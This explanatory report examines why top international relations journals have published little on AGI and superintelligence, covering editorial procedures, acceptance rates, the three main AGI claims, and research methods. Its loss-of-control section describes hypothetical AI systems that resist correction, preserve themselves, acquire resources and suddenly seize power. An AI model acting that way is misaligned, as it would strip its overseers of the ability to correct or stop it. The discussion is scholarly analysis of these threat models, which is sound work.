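# How International Relations Journals Have Received Arguments About AGI and Superintelligence

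## How international relations journals choose articles, and what the AGI arguments claim

International relations (IR) is the academic study of how states and other political actors deal with one another in war, diplomacy, trade and international institutions. IR scholars publish much of their research in peer-reviewed journals, where outside experts review each research article before publication. Five of the best known are International Security, International Organization, World Politics, International Studies Quarterly and Security Studies.

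In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that would far surpass human intellect. Since then a growing number of writers have argued that advanced AI could transform the world economy and military power within decades, that humans could lose control of it, and that the first state to build it could dominate the rest. War and the balance of power are traditional subjects of IR, yet for years the leading IR journals published almost nothing on these arguments. Understanding this record requires knowing how editors and reviewers choose articles and what each argument assumes.

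### From submission to publication

Under International Security's *Submission Guidelines*, an author submits an anonymized manuscript of 8,000 to 15,000 words with a cover letter and a short summary. One or more editors read the manuscript. If they find it unsuitable, they reject it without outside review (a "desk rejection"). Otherwise they send it to two or three external reviewers. The author and reviewers do not learn each other's identities.

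At International Security, favourable reviews put a manuscript on a short list but do not guarantee publication. All the editors choose the articles for each quarterly issue from that list, and they hold few accepted articles over, so a manuscript competes with whatever else is ready at the time. The editors may also ask for a revision without committing to publish it. They often accept the revised version, but they reject several each year. A decision usually takes no more than three to four months, and editing and production take another five or six.

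World Politics has a more formal procedure, described in its *Editorial Policies and Procedures* of May 2019. Members of an editorial committee screen every manuscript. They reject any that is not an academic piece or whose scholarship is not good enough to merit review. A manuscript must also engage with theoretical debates in social science, discuss political phenomena empirically, and try to make an important and innovative contribution. The editors do not learn the author's name until they have made the final decision. Two negative reviews bring automatic rejection, even if a third reader admires the manuscript. When reviewers disagree, the committee either rejects the manuscript or seeks another opinion. Accepted manuscripts have typically had at least three readers.

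According to its *Review process*, International Organization publishes about 5 percent of the manuscripts it receives. The editors judge about 40 percent not ready or appropriate for external review, so about one in twelve of those that reach reviewers is published. The desk-rejection rate seems to have varied over time, since an undated set of guidelines for the journal puts it at 30 percent.

Security Studies' *About this journal* page, which carries citation figures for 2023, lists an acceptance rate of 11 percent. It also lists a median wait of 9 days from submission to first decision, and 75 days for manuscripts that go out to reviewers. At least half of first decisions therefore come within nine days, which is too fast for most outside reviews, so the editors probably make most first decisions alone.

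The figures for International Security are rougher. The journal received 280 article manuscripts between April 2022 and March 2023, according to a notice reproduced by the aggregator X-MOL. The Belfer Center's *International Security*, an older, undated profile from the Harvard research centre that houses the journal, describes nearly 300 authors a year competing for about 20 places. With 20 places, the acceptance rate would be about 7 percent on either count. All these acceptance rates are for all subjects combined, and they are so low that the rejection of any single manuscript is weak evidence about how editors regard its topic.

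### How the five journals differ

Sean Lynn-Jones worked on the editorial team of International Security from 1987 to 2018 and read every submission for much of that time. In *Scholarly Research & Policy Relevance*, Lynn-Jones places International Organization, International Studies Quarterly and World Politics among the general scholarly IR journals. International Security and Security Studies concentrate on security. Foreign Affairs, Foreign Policy and Survival also publish articles on security policy but are not refereed.

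International Security is the journal closest to government. Lynn-Jones cites a survey of security journals which found that it publishes more articles with explicit policy recommendations than any other. He attributes this mainly to its editors' choices, and partly to its home in a school of public policy and an endowment that has usually paid for an editor with no teaching duties. The journal's author guidelines list four kinds of article (policy, theory, history and technology), and an article needs to make only one kind of contribution. Jacqueline Hazelton, then the journal's new executive editor, wrote in *A Message from the Executive Editor of International Security* (2022), on the IR blog Duck of Minerva, that most authors concentrate on a single theoretical, historical, empirical or policy contribution.

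According to the same guidelines, the editors of International Security want new conclusions or new evidence, and they favour articles that challenge conventional wisdom over those that repeat it. They prefer broad topics to narrow ones. An article should still interest readers in perhaps a decade or more, and an intelligent nonspecialist should be able to follow it. The editors reject short, undocumented papers of opinion and advocacy, and they rarely consider highly technical work. They also rarely seek articles on a particular topic, so the journal's contents depend heavily on what authors choose to submit.

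International Organization began with a narrower scope. According to Lynn-Jones, it gradually broadened from international political economy to IR in general in the 1980s. Its editors now look for theories that apply beyond a single case, advances in social scientific knowledge and new empirical insights. The journal's undated guidelines allow manuscripts that propose a solution to a current world problem, but the editors prefer those that also apply theory or address general questions that scholars already debate.

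World Politics, which covers comparative politics as well as IR, has the strictest written rules. Its *Guidelines for Contributors*, revised in September 2019, require original empirical research in every research article. They exclude opinion pieces, policy pieces, political theory, historical articles and accounts of current affairs. Both of the journal's policy documents date from its years with Cambridge University Press; Johns Hopkins University Press took over in January 2023.

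An article in Security Studies may answer an explanatory puzzle, present original empirical research, or engage critically with a core theoretical concept. Its editors say it is not a policy journal, although they encourage authors to spell out policy implications, and they warn that purely descriptive articles will fail. A conceptual article on security with no new data therefore fits the journal's published aims but falls outside those of World Politics.

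International Studies Quarterly belongs to a professional body, the International Studies Association, and its *About the journal* invites theoretical, empirical and normative work. A former editor explained in Duck of Minerva's *Reflections on Journal Editing* that, because an association owns the journal, its editors answer to the association's leadership and have a duty to its various constituencies. International Security, International Organization and World Politics do not belong to an association.

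### The vocabulary of the AI arguments

Armies and companies have long used narrow AI, which is built for a specific task such as image recognition or targeting support. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, but definitions vary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a study of expert statements, applies the term to systems that can automate most tasks humans perform, not just cognitive ones.

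Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every cognitive domain, a definition close to Bostrom's. Some writers set a higher threshold. Amadori and colleagues, for example, include AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Because the term is defined by effects, several narrow systems together might qualify even if none of them is an AGI, while an AGI that nobody used would not.

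An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving their successors. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and Bostrom gave it a simple form in *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. While humans do the research, effort grows only as fast as laboratories can hire people and buy equipment, but once AI does the research, effort grows with the AI's capability. If recalcitrance then stays constant, capability doubles at regular intervals. If each gain becomes harder in proportion to the capability already reached, the two effects cancel, and capability rises by the same amount each year with no explosion.

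Shortages of computing power or energy could also slow the process. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect an intelligence explosion reply that AI could ease these shortages, for instance by speeding up the design and production of better chips.

According to measurements by the research organisation METR, cited by Amadori and colleagues, AI systems could complete tasks of about 15 minutes on their own in February 2025. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. Methods for aligning and monitoring it remain imperfect.

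### The three claims as premises and conclusions

Each claim combines premises about technology with premises about politics, and IR reviewers are expert only in the political ones. World Politics, for example, takes its referees from the social sciences. A scholar of nuclear strategy can judge whether a state would attack a rival on the verge of a breakthrough, but has no special expertise on whether AI can take over AI research.

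The claim about transformative AI runs as follows.

1. Within decades, developers can build AI that does most cognitive work as well as capable humans. (Technology)
2. Running this AI costs less than employing people for the same work, and its operators can run many copies at once. (Technology)
3. Companies, governments and armed forces adopt it widely, and neither law nor public opposition holds them back for long. (Politics)
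4. Therefore AI changes the economy and military power on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

A reader can accept much of this and still reject the other two claims. Amadori and colleagues use the term "replacement doctrine" for a broad family of views in which AI takes over some or most human tasks without overturning the economic and geopolitical order. Some people who hold these views expect machines to replace nearly all human labour, but they still expect people to take part in the economy as owners of capital and as consumers. They also do not expect one state to gain a military technology that defeats all others.

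Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose aims differ from theirs. Bostrom's case for it rests on two ideas. One is that intelligence and goals are independent, so that a very capable system could in principle pursue almost any final goal, including one its makers never intended. The other is that very different goals supply the same intermediate reasons for action. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running, acquires resources and prevents others from changing its goals. No malice or consciousness comes into the argument, which takes this form:

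1. Developers can build superintelligence. (Technology)
2. They will not have a reliable method of giving it the aims they intend by the time they can build it. (Technology)
3. A superintelligence with other aims has reason to resist correction, and enough ability to succeed. (Technology)
4. Companies and governments build and deploy it all the same, because they underestimate the danger or fear that a competitor will get there first. (Politics)
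5. Therefore humans lose control.

Writers disagree about how people would lose control to AI. At one extreme, Amadori and colleagues describe a single system that cooperates at first and then suddenly seizes power. At the other, people hand over economic, political and social functions one at a time until they can no longer take them back. Politics matters much more in the gradual version, because the outcome depends on what institutions choose to delegate and whether they can reverse the choice.

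The dominance claim concerns a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. In Bostrom's book, that actor could be a state, a company, or the AI itself. Most later writing on security is about states gaining such a lead, and that version of the claim has more steps than the other two claims.

1. AI systems take over most or all of the work of AI research, and progress speeds up sharply. (Technology)
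2. A small lead at that moment becomes a very large difference in capability. (Technology)
3. The leading state can turn this difference into weapons and defences that defeat its rivals' forces, nuclear forces included. (Technology, though judging what would defeat a nuclear force also takes knowledge of strategy)
4. Its rivals do not steal the technology, sabotage the project or attack while they still can. (Politics)
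5. The leading state keeps its own AI under control. (Technology)
6. It is willing to use or threaten force to preserve its position, and it holds together at home. (Politics)
7. Therefore the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI can dominate the others lastingly.

The second premise depends heavily on the speed of progress. Suppose two states follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 64, so the same six-month lead may matter more militarily.

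The hardest test for the weapons premise is the secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing any first attack. A state with this ability can deter even a much stronger opponent. Proponents of the dominance claim expect advanced AI to remove that protection. Amadori and colleagues list the means described in the proponents' writings, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's capacity to retaliate, missile defences good enough to undermine mutual assured destruction, huge swarms of coordinated drones, and automated factories that multiply arms production.

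Some proponents hope to avoid force. In the version Amadori and colleagues describe, a coalition of democracies aligned with the United States keeps its lead and uses it to press other states to agree not to build such systems. Its advocates treat China as a serious contender and do not confidently predict that the coalition would win.

Amadori and colleagues find that the dominance and loss-of-control camps largely agree on how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. But the dominance camp assumes that the operators of a superintelligence will be able to control it, and the loss-of-control camp denies this. Amadori and colleagues add that even if the operators keep control, it is unclear whether the state that won a race to superintelligence could remain internally stable.

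## What the journals published on AI and what they left out

IR scholars first asked in the early 1990s how AI might alter international politics, and research on the subject has grown quickly since the late 2010s. Most of it concerns weapons, disinformation and regulation, and little concerns AGI.

### What IR scholars wrote about

Ingvild Bode, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, reviewed research on AI and international relations for the RUSI Journal in 2024. In *AI Technologies and International Relations*, Bode sorts this research into four themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Most authors use established IR concepts. Bode also identifies three newer lines of work, in which scholars rethink what technology is, look beyond the idea of an AI arms race, and examine which actors matter.

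Bode cites little from the five leading journals. The exceptions include Robert Jervis's 1978 article in World Politics on the security dilemma, the problem that one state's defensive measures can frighten others, and a 2022 article in International Security on why drones have not revolutionized war. The cited research on AI itself comes from outlets such as the Journal of Strategic Studies, Survival, the Texas National Security Review and the European Journal of International Relations. No cited title mentions AGI or superintelligence. A nine-page review has to be selective, and Bode omits at least one relevant article from the five journals, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay's 2022 article in International Security, which is also about narrow AI and argues that it makes human judgment more important in war.

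A second review of the field, *AI IR* (Baele, Bukhari and colleagues), appeared in International Studies Review in May 2024 as a forum of short linked essays. It describes a "thriving yet still fragmented" literature and treats talk of an "AI revolution" with caution. The manuscript of its introduction, *Charting AI IR* (Baele and Bukhari), opens with much larger claims, drawn from a survey of 480 AI researchers. In that survey, 73 percent thought automation likely to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. Over a third thought AI might plausibly cause a disaster this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.

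Baele and Bukhari divide the IR literature into work on war, on law and norms, and on strategy. Almost all the work they describe is narrower than those two survey results. They conclude that AI mostly widens existing gaps and intensifies existing rivalries, because the states and companies best placed to use it are already dominant.

Each of the three AGI claims has a smaller counterpart in the literature they review:

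| Claim about advanced AI | Nearest subject in the IR literature | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI transforms the economy and military power | A "revolution" in warfare | Covers the armed forces, and leaves aside the automation of most work |
| Humans lose control | Automated command systems that escalate a nuclear crisis | The machines malfunction or act too fast, but have no aims of their own to defend |
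| The first state to build it dominates | A "first mover effect" in military decision-making | The leader decides better and acts more aggressively, but does not gain lasting control over all others |

The third row comes closest. Baele and Bukhari describe a 2017 scenario by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan in which one state gains a decisive advantage in analysis and decision-making. They contrast this with Michael Horowitz's view that AI is spreading so widely through civilian industry that no state will keep such an advantage for long.

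General scepticism about AI does not explain the gap. In their forum essay, Christopher Whyte, Scott Cuomo and Benjamin Jensen observe that IR writers usually treat AI as revolutionary and a transformation of warfare as inevitable. They complain that much of this work amounts to "bigger, faster, smarter, better" stories, which writers deduce from the technology's features because they lack empirical evidence. They also point out that many analyses start from the characteristics of narrow AI, and they ask how far such assumptions hold for more self-directed systems. They advise studying institutions and societies more and the technology less. An author who followed this advice would have little to say about AGI, since most premises of the AGI arguments are technological.

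Kenneth Payne, another contributor, describes changing position while writing. A year earlier, Payne would have concluded that AI lacks the understanding of other minds that strategy requires, but progress in large language models persuaded Payne that machines might soon have some version of it. Payne shows more interest than the forum's other contributors in what AI might become, but the essay is about how machines would make strategic decisions and does not predict AGI.

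Some authors mention AGI only to set it aside. Bhaso Ndzendze and Tshilidzi Marwala did so in a 2023 book that tests each major IR theory against AI. In *Review*, on the website E-International Relations, Arsenault (2023) reports that they distinguish narrow from general AI, note that the systems in use are narrow, and infer that fears of superintelligent machines replacing states in the near future are unwarranted. Arsenault approves of the distinction as a guard against hyperbole, but criticizes Ndzendze and Marwala for not asking whether non-human agents could eventually challenge the realist view of states as the main actors.

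Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the most direct statement about the gap in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), which argues that a Sino-American race to AGI would be dangerous. They write that IR scholars "have focused overwhelmingly on the impact of 'narrow AI'". They give no count, and they have some reason to describe the gap as wide because they propose to fill it. But their footnotes support the claim. For the idea that the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world, they cite Bostrom's book, an online essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an article in Isonomia Quarterly and two chapters from a volume on AI safety, none of which comes from the five leading journals.

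The same footnotes contain an exception from a refereed IR journal. When Rendall and colleagues discuss how humans and an advanced AI might each fear a first strike by the other, they cite a page near the end of a 2016 article by Kareem Ayoub and Payne in the Journal of Strategic Studies. So at least one specialist journal published something on the subject two years after Bostrom's book.

In May 2026, a task force of the American Political Science Association released the opening chapter of its report, *Introduction: Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science*. The report has sections on national security and international relations, and an epilogue on AI agents. According to the chapter's abstract, the report's recurring themes are the power of a few AI companies, opaque and unrepeatable model outputs, bias, and the lack of agreed benchmarks. The abstract mentions neither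 AGI nor loss of control.

### How to count the missing articles

Nobody appears to have published a count of articles on AGI or superintelligence in the five journals. The reviews make it very likely that the number is small, but they don't show how small it is or whether such a small number is unusual for a new and speculative subject.

A useful count would cover all five journals from 2014, when *Superintelligence* was published, to the present. It would also cover some journals that published more on AI, such as the Journal of Strategic Studies and the Texas National Security Review. If AGI were missing from those journals too, the cause would more likely lie in the discipline as a whole than in the habits of its most selective journals.

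The search should cover full texts, because an article on nuclear deterrence may discuss superintelligence without naming it in the title. Suitable terms include "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence", "transformative AI", "human-level AI" and "intelligence explosion". Some terms produce false matches, because "AGI" also stands for adjusted gross income and "loss of control" is common in writing about nuclear crises. Some articles may describe AGI without using any of these terms, so the researchers would also need to read every article whose abstract mentions AI.

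The denominator would be the number of research articles, excluding book reviews, editorials and correspondence. Public records make these easy to count. RePEc, a bibliographic database, lists the contents of International Organization issue by issue. The journal's February 2026 issue has articles on industrial decline and political discontent, autocratic resilience, territorial stability, racism and air pollution. International Security publishes about 20 articles a year, so it alone would contribute some 240 for 2014 to 2025.

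The rule for coding articles matters most, because a loose one could turn a near-empty record into a respectable one. A workable rule has three grades:

- the article mentions AGI in passing;
- it discusses AGI as a possibility for at least a paragraph;
- its main argument depends on AGI or superintelligence.

An article on automated nuclear launch would reach the third grade only if the AI in it were an AGI. Two people should code each article separately and report how often they disagree.

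The result would still need a comparison, because these journals publish few articles on most subjects. The researchers should apply the same method to narrow AI, cyber conflict and engineered pandemics. A focus on technology does not in itself keep an article from being published. Cambridge University Press's list of the most downloaded *International Organization* articles for 2023 includes one on how dual-use technology shapes cooperation and another that used wargames to study hacking and nuclear stability. The wargames are especially relevant because they provided evidence on a kind of crisis that has not happened.

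### Rejection and lack of submissions

A journal may have no articles on AGI because its editors and reviewers rejected them or because hardly anyone submitted one, and readers can't tell which from the published record alone.

Suppose a journal accepts 6 percent of manuscripts, and that a manuscript on AGI has the same chance as any other. The probability that the journal rejects all of *n* such manuscripts is 0.94 to the power *n*, which is 83 percent for three submissions and about 4.5 percent for fifty. The table adds the acceptance rates of International Organization and Security Studies.

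| AGI manuscripts submitted | Chance of no publication at 5% (International Organization) | At 6% | At 11% (Security Studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 83% | 70% |
| 10 | 60% | 54% | 31% |
| 20 | 36% | 29% | 10% |
| 50 | 8% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

If the journals had received only three AGI manuscripts, publishing none would need no special explanation. Publishing none of fifty would suggest that AGI manuscripts do worse than average, though perhaps for good reason. Even fifty would be a small number for these journals. At 280 manuscripts a year, International Security would receive about 2,800 in a decade, and fifty would be less than 2 percent of them.

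The calculation oversimplifies by treating each submission as independent. Authors often send a rejected manuscript to the next journal, so fifty submissions across the field might represent only fifteen or twenty papers, and a weak paper is likely to be rejected everywhere. AGI manuscripts may also have a different acceptance rate from the average submission. If many came from philosophers or computer scientists unfamiliar with IR, reviewers might reject more of them for reasons unrelated to the topic.

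A lack of submissions does not rule out the influence of editors and reviewers either. A junior scholar who sees no articles on superintelligence in the journals, and whose job depends on publishing, may choose a safer subject or send the paper elsewhere. The editors' expected preferences would then shape what the journals published without a single rejection. Whether this happened can only be inferred, because authors leave no record of papers they decided not to write.

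Submission logs listing titles, abstracts, dates and decisions would show how many AGI manuscripts the journals received, how many the editors rejected without review, and how many were rejected after review. Researchers could then compare the acceptance rate with that of other manuscripts. Reviewer reports would show whether reviewers found the evidence weak, which is an ordinary reason to reject a paper, or objected to the subject itself, for example by calling it science fiction. Manuscripts rejected without review have no such reports, so researchers would have to rely on the editors' letters and notes. These records are confidential, but editors could release totals without naming anyone. None of the five journals appears to have done so for AGI.

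Interviews with authors could fill in some of the missing information. Researchers could collect preprints on the geopolitics of AGI, ask each author where the paper went next, and compare the answers with the published record. They would also need to interview scholars who considered the subject and dropped it. Authors who feel wrongly rejected might be more willing to reply, so the sample would probably overstate how often papers were rejected.

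The best first-hand account comes from the editors of *International Organization* and covers a single special issue. On 1 May 2025 they invited 4,000-word essays on the future of world order. The format suited an argument about AGI unusually well, since the editors wanted theoretically informed assessments of the future and the essays were too short to include the usual evidence. In *The Future of Global Governance and World Order*, Leeds, Mosley and colleagues (2025) report that they received 208 submissions by the 15 June deadline, sent some to outside reviewers, and published fifteen, or about 7 percent.

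In one of the fifteen essays, Weymouth argues that existing economic institutions are unsuited to governing platform companies and AI. Judging by the editors' summaries, none of the essays deals with AGI or superintelligence or focuses on changes in military technology.

Leeds and colleagues say some topics are missing because they received no submissions on them, and others because the submissions did not win enough support from reviewers and editors. They do not say which explanation applies to AI. They also suggest that essays on war and weapons may be absent because recent changes, including technological ones, have done little to alter scholars' basic understanding of conflict. Proponents of the dominance claim would dispute this.

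The special issue cannot show that its editors were hostile to papers on AGI. Even if ten of the 208 submissions had been about AGI, and the editors had picked fifteen at random, there would have been about a 46 percent chance of picking none of the ten. But the issue does weaken the explanation that the gap exists because journals' usual format discourages writing about the future. The editors relaxed that format and asked directly about the future, and they still published nothing on AGI.

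Fewer accounts come from authors. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky has complained about the field's silence on AGI, but either explanation could account for that silence. No author seems to have published the reviews or decision letters for an AGI manuscript that one of the five journals rejected.

### What surveys have asked IR scholars

Surveys could show whether scholars took AGI seriously but did not write about it. The obvious source is the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. TRIP polls IR scholars in the United States on current events, and its *Snap Polls* page lists 23 polls between March 2014 and summer 2025. Their announced topics include Ukraine, Iran, migration, COVID-19, the Zika virus and the football federation FIFA, but not AI.

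The full reports of three TRIP snap polls contain no questions on AI. In mid-2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made AI front-page news, Entringer Garcia Blanes, Gillooly and colleagues asked about President Biden's record, the Wagner mutiny in Russia, migration and gun violence (*TRIP Snap Poll 18 Report*, 2023). A year later, Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues asked scholars to rate the importance of nine foreign policy issues, which ranged from Gaza and Taiwan to trade and public health but did not include AI (*TRIP Snap Poll 19 Report*, 2024). The March 2026 poll was about the war with Iran (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, *TRIP Snap Poll 24 Report*, 2026).

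TRIP's researchers could ask about the arrival of AGI, or about a state gaining a decisive advantage from it, in the format they used in their 2024 poll. They asked scholars for the percentage chance that Russia would use or detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within two years, and then how confident the scholars were in their answers. About 700 of the 733 respondents gave a figure.

TRIP also runs longer faculty surveys. According to its *Faculty Survey Methodology*, they have run every two to five years since 2004, in more than two dozen countries, and cover teaching, research and engagement with policy. *Disciplinary Divides and Convergences* (Aydın and Dizdaroğlu, 2026) uses the 2022–23 round to compare IR scholars in Turkey and the United States. That round predates most of the progress that has since changed expectations about AGI.

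The snap polls also don't measure how many scholars study AI. The March 2026 questionnaire listed many research areas, but technology was not one of them. A specialist in military AI would probably have chosen international security, as 240 of 934 respondents did, or "other", as 66 did.

A future question on AGI would also have a participation problem. TRIP's response rate fell from about 33 percent in January 2015 to 7.5 percent in July 2024, when 379 of 5,087 scholars replied, and was 15.6 percent in March 2026. Respondents also differ somewhat from the profession. In the mid-2024 poll, full professors made up 47 percent of respondents but 41 percent of the population, while assistant professors made up 8 percent of respondents but 12 percent of the population. On a specialized topic, the larger risk is that scholars with strong views about AI would be the most likely to answer.

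Other organizations have already asked people in foreign policy such questions. Brandt and Segal asked foreign policy experts about the world of 2035 for the Council on Foreign Relations, and almost all agreed that AI laboratories are gaining power relative to governments (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*). In 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology asked current and former national security officials about AGI directly. The median respondent was 90 percent confident that AGI would arrive by 2040 (*Safety Takes a Back Seat*).

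## Evidence from historical cases and technologies without precedent

Reviewers at IR journals usually expect authors to test causal claims against past events, and three widely used methods textbooks explain how to design such tests. The national security officials surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology were confident that AGI would arrive by 2040, but reviewers would not accept that confidence as evidence of how AGI would affect world politics.

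### How authors support a causal claim

The best-known rules are those of King, Keohane and Verba (1994) in their textbook *Designing Social Inquiry*. They ask researchers to make their procedures public and to report how uncertain their conclusions are. They also require researchers to choose cases with "at least some variation on the dependent variable", the outcome to be explained. A scholar who studies only wars cannot find out what causes war, because the same conditions may have existed in many disputes that ended peacefully.

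Leaving out part of the range of outcomes also distorts the result. King, Keohane and Verba imagine a business school where each accounting course adds about $10,000 to a graduate's starting salary. A student who looks only at graduates earning at least $100,000 finds a gain of about $5,000 per course. Graduates who took few courses appear in that sample only if something else raised their pay, so the courses seem to matter less than they do.

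George and Bennett's *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* recommends "structured, focused comparison" for small numbers of cases. The researcher names the class of events the cases belong to, writes a set of general questions, and asks all of them about every case. Naming the class takes some thought, since one event can belong to several. Scholars have studied the Cuban missile crisis as a case of deterrence, crisis management and negotiation, among other things.

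Process tracing tests a theory within a single case by checking whether each step between cause and outcome happened as the theory predicts. *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (Van Evera, 1997) argues that the strength of such a check depends on two properties of the prediction. A prediction is certain if its failure would refute the theory, and unique if no other known theory makes it. A test of a certain but not unique prediction is called a hoop test. For example, a murder suspect who was out of the state that day is innocent, but being in town is not enough to show guilt. A test of a unique but uncertain prediction is called a smoking-gun test. A gun still smoking in the suspect's hand is strong evidence of guilt, but its absence does not establish innocence. Most predictions in politics are neither certain nor unique, so a single result seldom settles a question.

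Statistical tests usually need at least several dozen cases. Van Evera thinks case studies suit most theories of war better, because the historical record is much thinner beyond the fifteen or twenty best-documented cases. Scholars have still used statistics to study international crises. For example, Fearon (1994) tested a mathematical model of crisis bargaining in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, using Paul Huth and Bruce Russett's data on past attempts at deterrence.

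### A reviewer's questions about the dominance claim

The textbooks suggest what a reviewer would ask about a paper arguing that the first state to build AGI will dominate its rivals.

There are no historical cases of a state being first to develop AGI, and there can be at most one, since only one state can be first. An author can instead treat AGI as a member of a larger class of events, but the choice of class largely determines the conclusion.

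| Class of events | Example | What the leader gained |
|---|---|---|
| A new weapon of mass destruction | The atomic bomb, 1945 | The United States had a monopoly for four years but gained no lasting control over the Soviet Union |
| A new type of warship | HMS Dreadnought, 1906 | Britain's rivals built similar ships within a few years |
| A transformation of the economy | Britain's Industrial Revolution | Britain built a vast empire, but by 1914 Germany and the United States both made more steel |
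| Contact between societies with very different technology | Spain's conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires | Spain ruled for about three centuries, after epidemics and local allies had helped it to win |

An author who used only the Spanish conquests would be choosing cases by their outcome, as would a sceptic who used only the Dreadnought. Using all four rows would not solve the problem, because proponents and sceptics disagree about which row AGI belongs in.

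The historical record is biased towards states that survived. King, Keohane and Verba cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly's observation that Europe had some five hundred more or less independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. A study of how today's states caught up with technological leaders would omit those conquered before they could catch up. It would understate how often a lead ends in domination, which is a point in favour of the AGI claim.

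The reviewer would next ask how to measure the outcome. "Dominate" could mean that rivals lose the ability to retaliate, that they give in to demands they used to refuse, or that the leader stays far ahead for decades. The United States met a loose standard of dominance after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but not a strict one, since Russia kept its nuclear arsenal.

Scholars disagree about outcomes even in well-documented cases. In 1958 China shelled Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan, and the United States supported Taiwan. Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, point out that Russett counted this crisis as a success for deterrence, while Alexander George and Richard Smoke counted it as a failure. Richard Ned Lebow left it out because it was not acute enough.

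Van Evera asks only that a theory be falsifiable in principle, even if the data to test it do not exist yet. The AGI claim can meet this standard, because it would be false if a state built AGI and its rivals were still independent and well armed twenty years later. But a proponent could reply that the system was not general enough, or that progress after its arrival was too slow. To rule out such excuses, the author would have to say in advance how capable the AI must be, how fast it must improve and how soon dominance should follow.

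Even then, nobody could run the test before AGI arrived, and a true claim would be confirmed too late for anyone to act on the result. The author can do better by testing the claim's steps separately. In shortened form, they are:

lead in AI research → gap in AI capability → military superiority → lasting dominance

Van Evera counts one hypothesis for each pair of points in a chain, so the four points here yield six. Some can be tested now. Centuries of history provide evidence on whether military superiority leads to lasting dominance, and today's AI companies provide a rough test of the beginning of the chain. If AI speeds up AI research, the leading developers should pull away from the others as they automate more of their work. A shrinking gap would count against the claim, but a growing one would support it only weakly, because more money or better chips could also widen the gap.

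The middle step of the argument is hard to support because it requires a gap in AI capability to become a military advantage large enough to overcome nuclear weapons, and no past case closely resembles this. The author might show that governments already spy on AI laboratories or restrict chip exports because they fear being dominated, but that would be evidence of what governments believe, and they could be wrong.

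The textbook rules still allow research on this subject. King, Keohane and Verba write that an important topic is worth studying even with very little information, provided the author reports the uncertainty honestly. They use the extinction of the dinosaurs to show how to study a unique event. If a meteorite caused it, rock of the right age should contain iridium, a metal common in meteorites and rare on Earth, and geologists found it. Volcanic eruptions could also explain the iridium, so the finding is not decisive. But this kind of test depends on physical traces, which a future event has not yet left. Journals can also be stricter than the textbook. World Politics, for example, requires original empirical research in every article.

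### What an author can do without cases

One option is to reason by analogy, and the American atomic monopoly is an obvious comparison. Researchers could ask whether the United States failed to dominate the Soviet Union because it had too few bombs, did not want another war, or knew the monopoly would not last. Each explanation has different implications for AGI. George and Bennett would call such a study a plausibility probe, a preliminary look at whether a theory deserves a full test, though they warn against using the label to excuse weak evidence.

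An analogy cannot show that AGI would have the same effects as the bomb. George and Bennett say that scholars devised structured comparison partly to discourage decision-makers from relying on a single historical analogy. Van Evera criticizes older IR writing for "arguing by example". He argues that examples count as evidence only if they are at least roughly representative of the relevant data, or if the author studies one in enough detail to make it a proper case study.

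Deduction starts from general principles. For example, if states sometimes attack a rising rival before it becomes too strong, they might attack one that is close to building AGI. Van Evera accepts this kind of reasoning but says it "is not a test of a theory", because it only applies an already tested law to a new situation. Deduction works better for the political premises of the AGI arguments than for the technological ones, because scholars have studied preventive war for generations but have no tested law about machines that improve their successors.

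A formal model is a deductive argument written in mathematics, so readers can see every assumption and check every step. Robert Powell, a leading user of such models, argues in *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies* (1999) that theoretical arguments should be reproducible, as experiments are. He was replying in *International Security* to Walt (1999), who had complained that formal work in security studies was often rigorous but seldom original or well tested. Both points apply to AGI. A model of an AI race can show exactly how large the prize for winning must be before a state cuts corners on safety, but the modeller still has to guess its size.

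Wargames can produce new data. Van Evera lists conflict simulations among the few feasible experiments in political science. Researchers could tell some teams that their rival is six months from AGI and others that it is five years away, then compare how many attack. This would supply the variation in outcomes that history lacks. International Organization has published wargame research on hacking and nuclear stability. But players risk nothing by attacking. The designers also have to decide what AGI can do before play begins, so the results would be about how people react to AGI as the designers imagine it.

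### Nuclear strategy as a precedent

Nuclear strategy is the strongest evidence that IR doesn't need past cases to study a subject. No two states have fought a nuclear war, yet nuclear strategy became central to the field. A historian writing in the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* describes it as a powerful body of ideas, based largely on deductive reasoning, that began to form almost as soon as the first atomic bomb was dropped.

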